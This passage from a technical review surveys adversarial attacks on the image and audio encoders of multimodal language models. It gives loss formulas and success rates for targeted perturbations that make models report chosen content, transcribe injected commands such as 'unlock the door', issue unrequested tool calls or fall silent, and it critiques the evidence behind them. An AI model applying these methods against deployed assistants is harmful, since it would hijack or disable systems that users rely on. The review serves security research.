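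PA-Attack lowered scores by 75.1% on average over the same three models and five tests, again at 4 steps out of 255. VEAttack lowered them by 68.4% in the same comparison. The effect was much weaker on newer models, with Mei and colleagues reporting an average fall of 38.0% on Qwen3-VL-8B and InternVL2-8B even at 8 steps. Qwen3-VL's accuracy on questions about real-world scenes fell only from 73.3% to 57.0%. The tests differed from those for the older models, and most did not involve free captions, so the comparison doesn't show that newer encoders are harder to attack.

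An untargeted attack on a picture cannot remove information that is already in the question, and some questions contain enough information to be answered without the picture. For example, a model asked about the colour of a zebra in an altered picture may still answer black and white, because the language model can infer this from the word "zebra".

### Random targets on four open models

Zini and colleagues, whose tank and ambulance example opened this report, made the best measurements of targeted success with a known encoder. They paired 1,000 random pictures from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, with 1,000 random target pictures. Most pairs had nothing in common, so an attack might have to make a model describe a dog in a meadow as a bedside lamp. For each pair, they altered the first picture to reduce the mean squared error between the encoder's output for it and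 the output for the target.

Each model then described the altered picture in one sentence. A small language model, Granite-4.0-micro, judged whether that sentence matched the description of the target. In the untargeted experiment, it instead judged whether the sentence differed from the description of the original picture. The table gives success rates in percent, averaged over four runs.

| Model | Targeted, $\epsilon$ = 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.20 | Untargeted, $\epsilon$ = 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
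|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 9.2 | 20.9 | 25.0 | 93.7 | 97.7 | 97.5 |
| Granite-Vision-3.2-2B | 41.2 | 47.1 | 45.9 | 99.8 | 99.8 | 99.8 |
| FastVLM-7B | 26.4 | 27.7 | 29.5 | 99.8 | 99.6 | 99.4 |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 2.0 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 93.0 | 95.7 | 97.1 |

The standard deviation of the targeted rates between runs was at most 2.4 percentage points, so chance cannot explain the large differences between models. The budgets are large. The smallest, 0.05, is about three times the budget in the VEAttack table, and 0.20 is 51 steps out of 255. In the InstructTA tests, Wang and colleagues could see the changes at 16 steps. The Granite result does not depend on visible changes of that size, because the attack already achieves most of its success at 0.05.

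The judge's instructions were loose. Two sentences counted as matching if they shared "the same main idea, object, or action", and as different if they differed in any one of these, so "a dog sleeping" and "a dog running" could count as both. Zini and colleagues also report no control with unaltered pictures or random noise. Noise is a particular concern for the untargeted rates, since it caused about half of the damage in the classifier experiments by Abdelkader and colleagues. It is less of a concern for the targeted rates, because noise is unlikely to produce the description of one particular picture.

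### Why disruption is easier than steering

The rules for counting successes alone produce a large gap between untargeted and targeted success rates. If an attack scrambled the representation so badly that the model described one of 100 equally common objects at random, it would succeed in 99% of untargeted attempts and 1% of targeted ones, without any control over the output.

A targeted attack also has to reach one particular point instead of moving in whichever direction is easiest, and the random pairing often puts that point far from the start. In the experiments by Zini and colleagues, untargeted attacks almost always succeeded even at the smallest limit on pixel changes. Targeted success on Qwen nearly tripled as the limit increased, so the limit caused some of the failures there. On Granite and FastVLM, quadrupling the limit added less than five percentage points to targeted success.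 Most failures on those two models must have another cause, such as an optimisation that stops improving before it gets close enough, or a language model that reacts to the remaining error.

*InstructTA* reports a similar ceiling. On BLIP-2, success rose from 12.7% at 2 steps out of 255 to 51.9% at 8 and 60.5% at 16. It was still 60.4% at 64 steps, where the damage to the picture was obvious.

The two kinds of success pose different risks. A model that misdescribes an altered picture unpredictably can do harm if it moderates content or helps a blind user. An attacker who wants the model to report an ambulance needs the targeted result, and with random pairs that failed more than half the time on all four models. Real attackers can choose their pictures and may well succeed more often with an easier pair, such as two vehicles, but Zini and colleagues did not measure this.

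### The Phi result

Phi-3.5-Vision is the outlier, with about 2% targeted success at every budget. Zini and colleagues call it highly robust to targeted attacks and suggest studying its architecture. They did not test any explanation, but their figures make some less likely. Encoder size is probably not the reason, because Phi's encoder is almost as large as Granite's. A tight pixel budget probably isn't either, since quadrupling it did not raise the success rate. The encoder also seems to be sensitive to small changes, if the untargeted success rates of 93% to 97% are even roughly right.

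Even the 2% success rate may owe little or nothing to the attack. ImageNet's usual 1,000 categories include about 120 breeds of dog, so two random pictures both show dogs about 1.4% of the time. A lenient judge could count many of those pairs as successes without any attack. A control with unaltered pictures would show whether the attack on Phi had any effect.

The remaining explanations are conjecture. One is that Phi's software encodes a picture in tiles, while the attack matched only a single pass over the whole picture. That could destroy a precise match, although a disrupted picture would probably still look wrong. Running the attack and the model with the same single view would test this.

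The attack may also have matched the wrong layer. Zini and colleagues adapted it to each model because some models expose intermediate layers and others only final outputs, but they do not say which layer they used for each. In VEAttack, Mei and colleagues attacked LLaVA-1.5-7B through the class token, which that model discards, and the caption score still fell from 115.5 to 25.5. Attacking the patch tokens lowered it to 7.1. An attack on the wrong output can therefore cause a lot of damage, though it is much less likely to reach a chosen target. Phi's results would fit that pattern, but this is not evidence that the attack matched the wrong layer.

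The optimiser is a third possible cause. The paper describes an iterative sign method, in which each step moves every pixel by the same amount, but its printed procedure uses the raw gradient, so the step size depends on the gradient's size. If the experiments followed the printed procedure, an encoder with small gradients could have left the pixels almost unchanged. But Phi's untargeted success rose with the budget, which suggests that, at least in that experiment, the pixels reached the smaller limits.

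The choice of distance measure can matter as much. In VEAttack's untargeted tests on LLaVA-1.5-7B, attacks using cosine similarity lowered the caption score to 7.1, while those using Euclidean distance lowered it only to 39.6. Zini and colleagues used mean squared error, which is closely related to Euclidean distance. Nobody has made this comparison for targeted attacks on Phi.

Measuring how far the altered pictures were from the target in the encoder's output would narrow the possible explanations. If they were still far away, the optimisation failed. If they were close and Phi still described something else, then either the language model received different vectors or it is unusually sensitive to small errors. Until someone reports these distances, Phi's 2% is weak evidence of a robust design. Low rates are not unusual even when the encoder is known, as the 4% for LLaVA-1.5 and Otter shows.

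### From one encoder to other systems

Zini and colleagues argue that an attacker could prepare pictures on an open model and use them against any system with the same encoder. They tested each altered picture only on the model whose encoder they had used to make it, and they leave transfer to future work. The 72-billion-parameter Qwen, which has the same encoder as the small one, would have been a natural test.

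VEAttack, computed on CLIP's encoder, lowered caption scores by 94% to 95% on three models that pair this encoder with different language models. For targeted attacks, the best evidence comes from *InstructTA*, where success rates ranged from 16% to 52% across three models with the same encoder. A shared encoder therefore exposes all the systems that use it, but the success rate on one system is a poor estimate of the rate on another.

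None of these rates applies to a system whose encoder is secret. Mei and colleagues tried their CLIP-based pictures on models with other encoders, allowing changes of up to 16 steps out of 255. The caption score fell by 43% on MiniGPT-4 but by only 5% on Qwen-VL and 6% on mPLUG-Owl2. With half that limit, the same method had lowered the score of LLaVA-1.5-7B, which uses CLIP's encoder, by 97%. Pictures computed on FARE, a version of CLIP's encoder trained to resist attacks, lowered the scores more, by 27% on Qwen-VL and 91% on MiniGPT-4. Keeping the encoder secret therefore gave anything from strong protection to almost none. These attacks were untargeted, so they needed much less precision than targeted ones.

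## Audio experiments in which the encoder is known

In the image experiments, the attacker computed a new change for every picture. With live speech, an attacker has no time to do that and usually doesn't know what the user will say. Ziv and colleagues therefore looked for a single sound that an attacker could add to any recording to make a model transcribe a chosen phrase. Their December 2025 paper is the main evidence on targeted encoder-only attacks on audio. All its results come from one model, Qwen2-Audio-7B-Instruct, which Alibaba released in 2024.

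### From a phrase to a perturbation

The attacker starts with a written phrase such as "unlock the door", turns it into a recording with a text-to-speech program, and runs the recording through the spectrogram step and the encoder. The resulting vectors are the phrase's frames, which the attacker stores as the target. In Qwen2-Audio, each frame covers about 40 milliseconds (Chu, Xu and colleagues, 2024, *Qwen2-Audio Technical Report*), so a one-second phrase fills about 25 frames.

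A spoken target avoids a problem with matching the audio's vectors to those of a written instruction. Sound and text tend to occupy different regions of the vector space, and Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) say in *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection* that this often makes attacks that use a written target unstable or ineffective. With a spoken target, the attacker knows that at least one sound produces exactly the target frames.

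The attacker then adds the current perturbation $\delta$ to a batch of ordinary recordings, encodes the results and measures how far their frames are from the target's. The gradient gives the change to $\delta$ that brings the whole batch closer on average. The encoder's weights stay fixed and the language model never runs. With $x$ for an ordinary recording, $t$ for the synthesised phrase, and $E$ for the spectrogram step and encoder together, the attack solves

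$$\min_{\delta} \; \mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\mathcal{L}(E(x+\delta),\, E(t))\big] \quad \text{with every sample of } \delta \text{ between } -\epsilon \text{ and } \epsilon.$$

The average over recordings, $\mathbb{E}_x$, is what makes the perturbation universal. (An exactly linear encoder would make a close match for all recordings impossible, so the attack relies on the encoder's non-linear steps.)

The loss compares the two sequences frame by frame. If $A$ and $B$ each have $T$ frames, then

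$$\mathcal{L}(A,B) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}\big(1-\cos(A_i, B_i)\big).$$

Comparing frame by frame preserves the order of the sounds, which would be lost with a simpler loss that averaged the frames first and compared the two averages. Suppose the target has two frames, $(1,0)$ and then $(0,1)$. A recording that produces the same frames in reverse order has the same average, $(0.5, 0.5)$, so it would be a perfect match under the simpler loss, even though the frame-by-frame similarity is 0 at both positions. In speech, the simpler loss could fail to distinguish "dog bites man" from "man bites dog".

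Ziv and colleagues contrast their loss with another alternative, which joins all frames into one long vector and computes a single cosine. Frames with the largest norms dominate that cosine. If a frame of norm 10 matches its target perfectly and a frame of norm 1 is at a right angle to its target, the joint similarity is $100/101$, or about 0.99, whereas the per-frame average is 0.5. They call their version stricter but don't report how well the attack works with the other loss.

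A frame-by-frame target also requires the phrase to begin at the same point in every recording. An attacker who plays a sound into a room can't control when the user starts speaking, and the paper has no test in which the perturbation starts early or late.

### Results on unseen speakers

Ziv and colleagues computed one perturbation for each of three phrases, using LibriSpeech, a standard collection of English audiobook readings. They limited every sample of the perturbation to 0.02, on a scale where the waveform runs from −1 to 1. They tested on 1,000 utterances from each of three other sets of recordings: a harder part of LibriSpeech with different speakers, MInDS-14, which has telephone-style speech in American, British and Australian English, and Speech Commands, which has single words in one-second clips.

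Success required the exact phrase as the transcription, although for "Hey Qwen" they also accepted common spellings such as "quinn".

| Test recordings | "Hey Qwen" | "Unlock the door" | "I will delete your data" | Random noise, same limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MInDS-14 | 78.1% | 97.7% | 92.0% | 0.0% |
| LibriSpeech (harder part) | 79.4% | 94.5% | 89.0% | 0.0% |
| Speech Commands | 61.0% | 85.5% | 93.6% | 0.0% |
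| Average | 72.8% | 92.6% | 91.5% | 0.0% |

This criterion is demanding because the transcription must contain the target phrase and none of the original speech. A transcription that read "unlock the door" and then continued with the speaker's own sentence would count as a failure.

With 1,000 utterances, a measured rate of 90% has a sampling error of about two percentage points either way, so most of the differences between datasets are real for these three perturbations. The differences between phrases are less certain, because each phrase had only one perturbation and one synthesised recording, and the phrases might have ranked differently with another voice.

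Ziv and colleagues suggest that "Hey Qwen" did worst on Speech Commands because the clips are short and because of the particular speech sounds in them. Clip length can't be the whole reason, since the longest of the three phrases got its best result on those clips. The name may also contribute. "Qwen" isn't an English word, so the model could plausibly spell it many ways, and a list of accepted spellings may miss some.

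The noise control rules out chance, but nobody would expect random noise to produce one particular sentence. A more informative control, which the paper does not report, would be adding the spoken phrase itself at a volume low enough to meet the same limit. If faint speech were enough to change some of the transcriptions, the optimisation would explain less of the attack's success, and listeners might be able to make out the words.

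It also offers little evidence that people would overlook the perturbation. Ziv and colleagues call it imperceptible because the spectrogram looks almost the same with and without it, but they report neither a listening test nor a signal-to-noise ratio. If the speech has a typical level of 0.06 and the perturbation stays near its limit of 0.02, the speech has only nine times the power of the perturbation, a ratio of about 9.5 decibels, and most people would probably hear a hiss. Chen and colleagues measured a similar ratio, 9.9 decibels, for speech with perturbations they had computed under a per-sample limit. Those recordings scored 1.2 on a standard measure of speech quality that runs from about 1 to 4.5. This comparison is only a rough guide, because their attack was different and their limit probably was too.

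### A transcription is not an action

Ziv and colleagues describe their three phrases as tests of unauthorised activation, command injection and behavioural hijacking. In each case, they measured only whether the model wrote the phrase. The model was not connected to any door lock it could open or any data it could delete.

If the match is close enough, an assistant with the same encoder should respond as it would to a user who said the phrase aloud. "I will delete your data" is a poor example of hijacking, because the assistant would take those words as the user's and would probably ask what the user meant. To make the assistant threaten the user, an attacker would need a target recording that leads it to do so.

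The paper also concludes that safety measures at or after the language model are insufficient against attacks on the encoder. This conclusion has a good theoretical basis, since a language model can't distinguish two inputs that reach it as the same numbers. The experiment doesn't test the conclusion, though, because even a carefully safety-trained model has no reason to refuse to transcribe "unlock the door".

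Several other gaps limit what a defender can infer. Ziv and colleagues added the perturbation digitally and did not play it through the air. They tested no defence. They also did not try the same perturbation on a second language model with the same encoder, which would have most directly supported their broader claim that one perturbation could threaten many products that share an encoder. No independent replication seems to have appeared by October 2026.

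### What the encoder-only version saves

For comparison, Ziv and colleagues ran an end-to-end attack, which computes gradients through both the encoder and the language model to directly raise the probability of the target transcription. They ran both attacks for 1,000 updates on the same graphics card.

| | End-to-end | Encoder only |
|---|---|---|
| Peak memory | 15.51 GB | 7.81 GB |
| Time for 1,000 updates | 7 min 28 s | 2 min 2 s |

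The encoder-only attack needed half as much memory as the end-to-end attack and was 3.7 times faster. Each perturbation in the results table took 30,000 updates, or about an hour per phrase at this speed, compared with 3 hours and 44 minutes for the end-to-end attack.

These figures are per update, and the paper gives no success rate for the end-to-end attack. If that attack needed only 270 updates for every 1,000 the encoder-only attack needed to reach the same success rate, the two would take about equally long. The end-to-end attack might also have reached a higher final success rate. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much success an attacker gives up by ignoring the language model.

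The saving also isn't needed to make the attack practical here, since gaming cards with 24 gigabytes of memory could run either version. It would matter more for a system with a much larger language model. Even then, the greater advantage is that the attacker doesn't need the language model's weights, which are usually secret for commercial products.

### Is public Whisper enough?

Someone attacking a secret product built on Whisper would start from OpenAI's public copy, but the product's developer may have trained the encoder further.

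Qwen2-Audio's encoder probably differs from the public Whisper encoder. Chu and colleagues initialised it from Whisper-large-v3, and their training objective lists its parameters as trainable, along with those of the language model. They don't say whether they held the encoder fixed during any of the three training stages. *Qwen-Audio* (Chu, Xu and colleagues, 2023) describes the model's predecessor, which started from Whisper-large-v2 and was trained on more than 30 tasks covering speech, music and everyday sounds. *Enabling Auditory Large Language Models for Automatic Speech Quality Evaluation* (2024) states that this training adjusted the whole encoder while the language model stayed fixed, and that Qwen2-Audio follows the same architecture. Qwen2-Audio's developers therefore very likely trained the encoder further, but none of these papers measures how far it moved from public Whisper.

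Ziv and colleagues call the encoder Whisper-large-v3 but don't specify which copy they used. Presumably they used the one inside Qwen2-Audio, which anyone can download with the rest of the model. If so, their success rates apply to an attacker who has the victim's exact encoder. An attacker with only the public Whisper would be using a surrogate, which is the unknown-encoder setting.

Other evidence on how much this matters is mixed. The targeted attack of Wang, Yao and colleagues almost always failed on the image classifier whose developer had retrained every layer. For audio, *Muting Whisper* (2024) reports that a universal sound that silences Whisper is specific to the Whisper model for which it was computed, unless the attacker computes it using several models. However, *Beyond Waveform Robustness* (2026) reports that altered speech computed on Whisper-small also disrupted transcription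 by a smaller and a larger Whisper model. That attack was untargeted, so it didn't need to produce a particular phrase.

Because the weights of both Whisper and Qwen2-Audio are public, a simple direct test would be to compute a perturbation on public Whisper and count how often Qwen2-Audio transcribes the target phrase. Until someone runs this test, the rates of 73% to 93% are not evidence of how often an attacker with only public Whisper would succeed.

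Some developers leave the encoder unchanged. According to *Enabling Auditory Large Language Models for Automatic Speech Quality Evaluation*, the developers of SALMONN, another open audio model, froze the audio encoder and trained the connecting module and a small set of weights added to the language model. The public copy of Whisper is therefore identical to the one in SALMONN. However, SALMONN has a second encoder for sounds other than speech, and an attacker would have to deal with both.

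### Segments that play before the speech

Other researchers have computed universal sounds with access to the whole model. In *Muting Whisper*, the attacker puts the same 0.64-second sound in front of any recording. The sound acts as a spoken version of Whisper's end-of-output marker, so Whisper stops before transcribing anything. This worked on more than 97% of recordings.

*Universal Acoustic Adversarial Attacks for Flexible Control of Speech-LLMs* (Ma, Qian and colleagues, 2025) extended the method to Qwen2-Audio and to Granite-Speech, a speech model from IBM. The paper describes an attacker who can't see inside the deployed system, but Ma, Qian and colleagues computed the audio segments with gradients through the complete model. The attacker in their experiments therefore has full access to the model beforehand and only needs to supply audio during the attack.

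To silence a model, the attack raises the probability that the model writes the end marker first. The two larger models were harder to silence than Whisper. A 0.64-second segment silenced neither of them, but a 3.2-second segment silenced Qwen2-Audio on 99.9% of LibriSpeech test recordings. That segment was computed on English speech with an instruction to transcribe, but it also worked on at least 92% of recordings in French, Japanese and Chinese, and on 74% in German. It usually worked when the instruction was to translate the speech or identify the speaker's gender.

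Granite-Speech gave a less consistent result. With the 3.2-second segment, it returned an empty answer on 98.5% of recordings when it chose the most likely word at each step, but on only 46% when it used beam search, which follows several candidate answers at once and picks the best. Ma and colleagues explain that Granite's default beam search settings favour longer answers, so an empty one is rarely chosen. A success rate can thus depend on how the system chooses its words, even with the same sound and model.

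In another experiment, the text prompt told Qwen2-Audio to translate English speech into French, but the segment made it transcribe the speech in English instead. Without the attack, 81% of the output was in French. With it, 96% was in English, and the transcriptions were nearly as accurate as those the model produces when asked to transcribe. The segment had the same effect on a request to translate into Chinese, which had not been used to compute the segment.

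Ma and colleagues also made segments that silence the model for only some speakers. One silenced 92% of recordings of women and 15% of recordings of men. Another, aimed at men, silenced 71% of their recordings and left most of the women's intact. A third silenced 85% of English recordings and none of the French ones. A developer who tests an assistant with a narrow group of speakers could miss such an attack.

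These segments finish before the speech begins, so the speech doesn't interfere with them. That probably makes the attacker's task easier than the one Ziv and colleagues attempted. But a sound that lasts several seconds before anyone speaks is easier for a person to notice, and a system could check that part of the audio for it.

### Noise played through the air

In *Attacker's Noise Can Manipulate Your Audio-based LLM in the Real World*, Sadasivan, Feizi and colleagues (2025) played their sounds through a loudspeaker rather than only supplying them as audio files. Their targeted attack on Qwen2-Audio used the whole model, while their untargeted attack used only the encoder.

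For the targeted attack, Sadasivan and colleagues computed a few seconds of noise that makes the model write "Hey Qwen", "Hey Qwen, delete my calendar events" or "Hey Qwen, send money to X". In digital tests it succeeded every time in twelve combinations of phrase, duration and loudness limit, each tested with ten sampled answers to a single sound. Success again meant that the model produced the words. In the targeted tests the noise was the model's only input and the text prompt was empty, although Ziv and colleagues describe this work as noise mixed with a user's speech. Sadasivan and colleagues acknowledge that a real assistant may have a separate wake-word detector or ask for a password before it sends money.

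The researchers then played the noise from a laptop, recorded it with an iPhone 15 and gave the recording to the model. Noise computed without allowing for playback failed in all ten samples. When they simulated distortions such as shifts in time while computing the noise, success ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on which distortions they included. The best version still produced "Hey Qwen" in every sample after they changed the system prompt to tell the model to ignore background noise.

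This shows that a targeted sound can still work after being played through a loudspeaker and recorded by a microphone. It doesn't show how often this would work in practice, because the paper covers one laptop and one phone and gives no results for different distances or rooms. Changing the recording's sample rate by 20% in either direction reduced its success from 100% to zero, although the original file still worked after the same change. At every setting, audio compression also stopped the recording from working. Sadasivan and colleagues warn that an attacker who expects such processing could prepare for it.

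Their untargeted attack is closer to that of Ziv and colleagues, since it also uses gradients from the encoder alone and adds one fixed noise to many recordings. It pushes the encoder's output away from its original value:

$$\max_{\delta} \; \|E(x+\delta) - E(x)\|_2 \quad \text{with every sample of } \delta \text{ between } -\epsilon \text{ and } \epsilon.$$

The noise was computed on 100 clips of speech and tested on 2,000 others. An attack counted as successful if the perplexity was higher than for 99% of clean recordings. Perplexity is high when a model assigns low probability to the words it generates.

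| Limit on each sample | Success, random noise | Success, attack | Word error rate, random noise | Word error rate, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 5.7% | 15.5% | 21% | 28% |
| 0.1 | 17.2% | 62.8% | 21% | 55% |

The word error rate compares each transcription with the model's own transcription of the clean recording. At the smaller limit, the attack raised this rate little more than random noise did. When the audio was played through the air at the larger limit, the average perplexity was 14 for the attack, 3 for random noise and 1 for clean speech. Those averages come from 25 recordings, and the results varied widely between recordings, but they are the only evidence here that noise computed from an encoder alone still has an effect after playback.

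The digital results are hard to reconcile with those of Ziv and colleagues. On the same model, the untargeted attack left roughly half the words intact with a limit of 0.1, whereas Ziv and colleagues replaced the entire transcription in most cases with a limit of 0.02. Untargeted attacks are normally easier, and a perturbation that makes the model transcribe almost any speech as "unlock the door" would also be a very strong untargeted attack. The amount of training speech may explain part of the gap, since 100 short clips are few for a universal perturbation. The difference in objectives may also contribute, because moving the encoder's output a long way doesn't necessarily erase the words, while a target phrase gives the language model something definite to write. Neither explanation has been tested, which makes the lack of a replication more important.

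### What access to the language model adds

The results on Qwen2-Audio look as if full access brings success close to 100%, but the attacks faced different tasks.

| Attack | Access | Where the sound goes | What counts as success | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ziv and colleagues | Encoder | Over any speech | Transcription is exactly the phrase | 73–93% |
| Sadasivan and colleagues, untargeted | Encoder | Over any speech | Unusually high perplexity | 15–63% |
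| Sadasivan and colleagues, targeted | Whole model | Alone | Output is the phrase | 100% |
| Ma and colleagues, silencing | Whole model | Before any speech | Empty output | 99.9% |

A fair comparison would use the same phrase, recordings and limit for both levels of access. Ziv and colleagues ran an end-to-end attack under those conditions but reported only its cost.

Access to the language model widens the choice of goals. An encoder-only attacker needs a target recording, and the victim then responds as it would to that recording. The attack that turns translation into transcription has no such recording, because the correct output is different for every speaker and sentence. An attacker with gradients from the written answer can specify the desired output and optimise a sound to produce it.

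Whole-model attacks have also produced more than written phrases. Chen and colleagues computed altered audio that works under user requests the attacker hasn't seen. Across 13 audio models, the attack's average success rate ranged from 79% to 96%, depending on the kind of misbehaviour. The audio also made the three models that could call tools issue valid calls the user had not requested, such as web searches and file downloads. One of them, Voxtral-Mini, often asked the user to confirm before it sent an email, which lowered success on that task to 59%. A confirmation step can therefore stop some attacks even after the model has accepted the false instruction. Nobody has yet shown an encoder-only audio attack that triggers a tool.

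However, an attack computed with access to one language model can work less well on others. Chen and colleagues computed audio on Voxtral-Mini and tested it on a larger model with the same audio encoder but a different language model. The average success rate was more than a third lower than on the hosted version of Voxtral-Mini. A perturbation computed with only the encoder isn't fitted to a particular language model, so it might transfer better.

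An attacker who only wants to disrupt a model's answers may gain nothing from the language model's gradients. *SoundBreak* (2026) attacked the audio input of models that process video, sound and text together. Attacks on the audio encoder's output did consistently more damage than attacks on the written answer or on the language model's internal layers. Their effect also depended on the encoder. A perturbation computed on the encoder of VideoLLaMA2 lowered the cosine similarity between clean and altered sounds to 0.50 on that encoder, but only to between 0.62 and 0.75 on three others. *SoundBreak* describes this as a failure to transfer. But a similarity of 0.62 could still be a considerable change, and a score for random noise on each encoder would help show how much of the change came from the attack.

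## Image experiments in which the encoder is unknown

Many companies don't say which image encoder their product contains, and some train their own. Someone attacking such a system has to compute the change to the image on a surrogate encoder $E_S$. The attacker brings $E_S(x')$ close to $E_S(t)$, but the victim's answer depends on $E_V(x')$, where $E_V$ is the victim's encoder. Even if the two encoders group all ordinary photographs the same way, they can group an altered photograph differently.

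### Why a match might carry over

Encoders trained on captions share a task, so if the captions distinguish ambulances from tanks, the encoders' features must too. Those features can have different coordinates in each encoder, because rotating all the vectors leaves the distances between them unchanged. But two encoders can also learn the same distinction from different details in the pixels, and then a change that fools one may not affect the other.

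A simplified model with invented numbers shows why attackers use several surrogates at once. Suppose each encoder has some features that it shares with all the others and some that are private to it. One step of pixel changes can lower a surrogate's loss by 3 if it acts on the private features, or by 2 if it acts on the shared ones. With a single surrogate, the attack therefore acts on the private features, which has no effect on the victim. With four surrogates, acting on one surrogate's private features lowers the average loss by only $3/4$, while acting on the shared features still lowers it by 2, so the attack acts on the features that the victim also has.

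Nobody has shown directly that real encoders divide up like this. In *Penny Wise, Pixel Foolish*, a study of shopping agents, Qian and Kang (2026) state that all models built on CLIP share a similar geometry, but they don't measure it. The experiments in this section test only the consequence, which is whether attacks carry over.

### Target text or target picture

In 2023, Zhao, Pang and colleagues, in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Large Vision-Language Models*, compared two ways to aim an attack at a sentence that the victim should return. CLIP-style surrogates have a text encoder $G$ as well as an image encoder $E_S$, so the attacker can match the altered picture to the target sentence $c$ directly:

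$$\max_{x'} \; E_S(x') \cdot G(c).$$

The alternative is to have an image generator, such as Stable Diffusion, draw a picture $t$ from the sentence, and to match that picture:

$$\max_{x'} \; E_S(x') \cdot E_S(t).$$

On the surrogate, matching the text looks far better than matching a picture. For one CLIP encoder, the average similarity between picture and target sentence was 0.14 before the attack, 0.57 after text matching and 0.30 after picture matching. The generated pictures of the target scored only 0.31, so by this encoder's measure, the text-matched pictures fit the sentence almost twice as well as a real illustration of it.

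The order reversed on the victim models. Zhao, Pang and colleagues changed each pixel value in ImageNet photographs by at most 8 out of 255 and asked each model what the picture contained. The table gives the average similarity between the reply and the target sentence, measured with five CLIP text encoders.

| Victim | Unaltered picture | Text matching | Picture matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP | 0.45 | 0.48 | 0.76 |
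| UniDiffuser | 0.40 | 0.66 | 0.70 |
| BLIP-2 | 0.45 | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 0.42 | 0.44 | 0.52 |
| Img2Prompt | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.48 |
| LLaVA | 0.39 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

These are similarity scores, not success rates, and unrelated sentences score about 0.4. Neither method had much effect on LLaVA or Img2Prompt. BLIP also served as a surrogate, so its score may have risen so much because the attacker knew its encoder. The text-matching results for BLIP and BLIP-2 are identical on all five text encoders, which is probably a copying error. When Zhao, Pang and colleagues also let the attacker query the victim hundreds of times per picture, the score for LLaVA rose to 0.54.

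They attribute the weakness of text matching to overfitting, and the score of 0.57 supports this. Pictures and sentences, like sound and text, tend to occupy different regions of the vector space. Moving a picture's vector all the way towards a sentence's vector therefore probably puts it where no real picture lies, by exploiting details of that one surrogate. Matching a target picture is safer because every encoder has a vector for it, and the victim's language model has learned to read such vectors. Most later methods kept the target picture.

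### Methods since 2023

AnyAttack (2025) replaces the step-by-step search with a network trained on a large collection of pictures to turn a target picture into a perturbation, so most of the computing happens once, in advance. The perturbations are fairly easy to see. *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) showed ten people 40 altered pictures, ten from each of four methods, and asked them to pick the 20 that looked most altered. They picked 84% of AnyAttack's pictures but 30% of M-Attack's, although both methods could change each pixel by at most 16 steps.

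M-Attack is the method on which most recent work builds. At each step it cuts a random region out of the altered picture and another out of the target picture, and it brings the two regions closer under several surrogates:

$$\max_{\delta} \; \mathbb{E}_{j}\Big[\cos\big(E_j(\text{crop}(x+\delta)),\, E_j(\text{crop}'(t))\big)\Big].$$

Here $j$ runs over the surrogates, which are CLIP encoders that differ in the size of the squares they cut pictures into. Because the attack matches random regions, its pattern has to work in many partial views. If it matched only whole pictures, it could rely on a pattern that works at one position and size. Matching random regions probably also helps against victims that resize a picture or encode it in tiles.

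Other methods change which vectors the attack matches. FOA-Attack matches patch tokens as well as the class token, which many victim models discard. IPGA, published in August 2025, passes the encoder's output through a pretrained projector and matches the projector's output. InstructTA had already used a Q-Former in a similar way. The idea is that a projector trained to extract the information a language model uses will keep the relevant details and drop some of the encoder's peculiarities.

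V-Attack, from November 2025, changes the "value" vectors in the encoder's attention layers to try to replace one object without disturbing the rest of the scene. Each image patch produces a value vector, and the layer's output for a patch is a weighted sum of the values from all patches. A value vector is therefore more specific to its patch than the output, which mixes information from the whole image.

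### How well targeted attacks now reach an open model

Zhao, Li and colleagues tested several of these methods on InternVL3.5-8B, an open model from Shanghai AI Laboratory, using 100 pairs of pictures and a limit of 16 steps. Its predecessor, InternVL3, uses the InternViT encoder rather than CLIP, and version 3.5 presumably uses one from the same family. Human annotators had written keywords for each target, and a language model checked whether the victim's description contained them. The table shows how often at least a quarter of the keywords appeared.

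| Method | Surrogates | At least a quarter of the keywords |
|---|---|---|
| AttackVLM (the 2023 method) | One | 13% |
| SSA-CWA (2023) | Several | 43% |
| AnyAttack | Several | 66% |
| M-Attack | Several | 95% |
| FOA-Attack | Several | 99% |
| M-Attack-V2 | Several | 99% |

The criterion is loose because a single correct word is enough, and the keyword lists seem to hold one to four everyday words. There is no result for unaltered pictures, and the 13% may be about what they would score by coincidence. Requiring every keyword gave much lower rates on commercial models. But coincidence can't explain a rise from 13% to 95%, and at 95% the attack usually gets some of the target's content through an encoder that the attacker never had.

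The limit of 16 steps is also loose enough that people can often notice the changes. Zhao, Li and colleagues showed people 25 untouched pictures and 25 altered by M-Attack-V2, their improved version of M-Attack, and asked them to label each one. At 16 steps, the participants recognised 42% of the altered pictures and wrongly flagged only 2% of the untouched ones. At 8 steps, they recognised 27%. "Imperceptible" is therefore too strong a word for these changes, although participants missed more than half of the altered pictures even when looking for changes.

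### Gradients that hardly agree

M-Attack works well despite a strange inefficiency. One would expect two heavily overlapping regions of the altered picture to have similar gradients on the pixels they share. To check this, Zhao, Li and colleagues held the target region fixed, drew two regions from the altered picture, and compared their gradients on the shared pixels, averaging the results over 200 runs.

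They measured overlap as the area two regions share divided by the total area they cover. For two squares 224 pixels wide, a sideways shift of 25 pixels gives a ratio of 0.8. Below that ratio, the cosine similarity between the gradients was under 0.1, which corresponds to an angle of at least 84 degrees. In M-Attack, where the target region changes too, the similarity between the gradients at one step and the next was almost zero, so the gradient at one step is almost no help in predicting the next.

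They trace this to how vision transformers, the networks CLIP usually uses to encode images, cut a picture into a fixed grid of squares. Suppose the squares are 16 pixels wide and the region moves 8 pixels to the right. Every square now contains half of one old square and half of its neighbour, so every input vector changes. The attention layers then weigh the squares differently, which changes the gradient everywhere. The gradients also have large values on only a few pixels, so two similar patterns offset by a few pixels can have a similarity near zero.

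A comparison with ResNet-50 supports this account. ResNet-50 is a convolutional network, which slides the same small filters across the whole picture instead of cutting it into a grid. In the examples that Zhao, Li and colleagues show, its gradient pattern stays much the same when the regions overlap. However, they show only a few pictures, and the two networks differ in other ways besides the grid.

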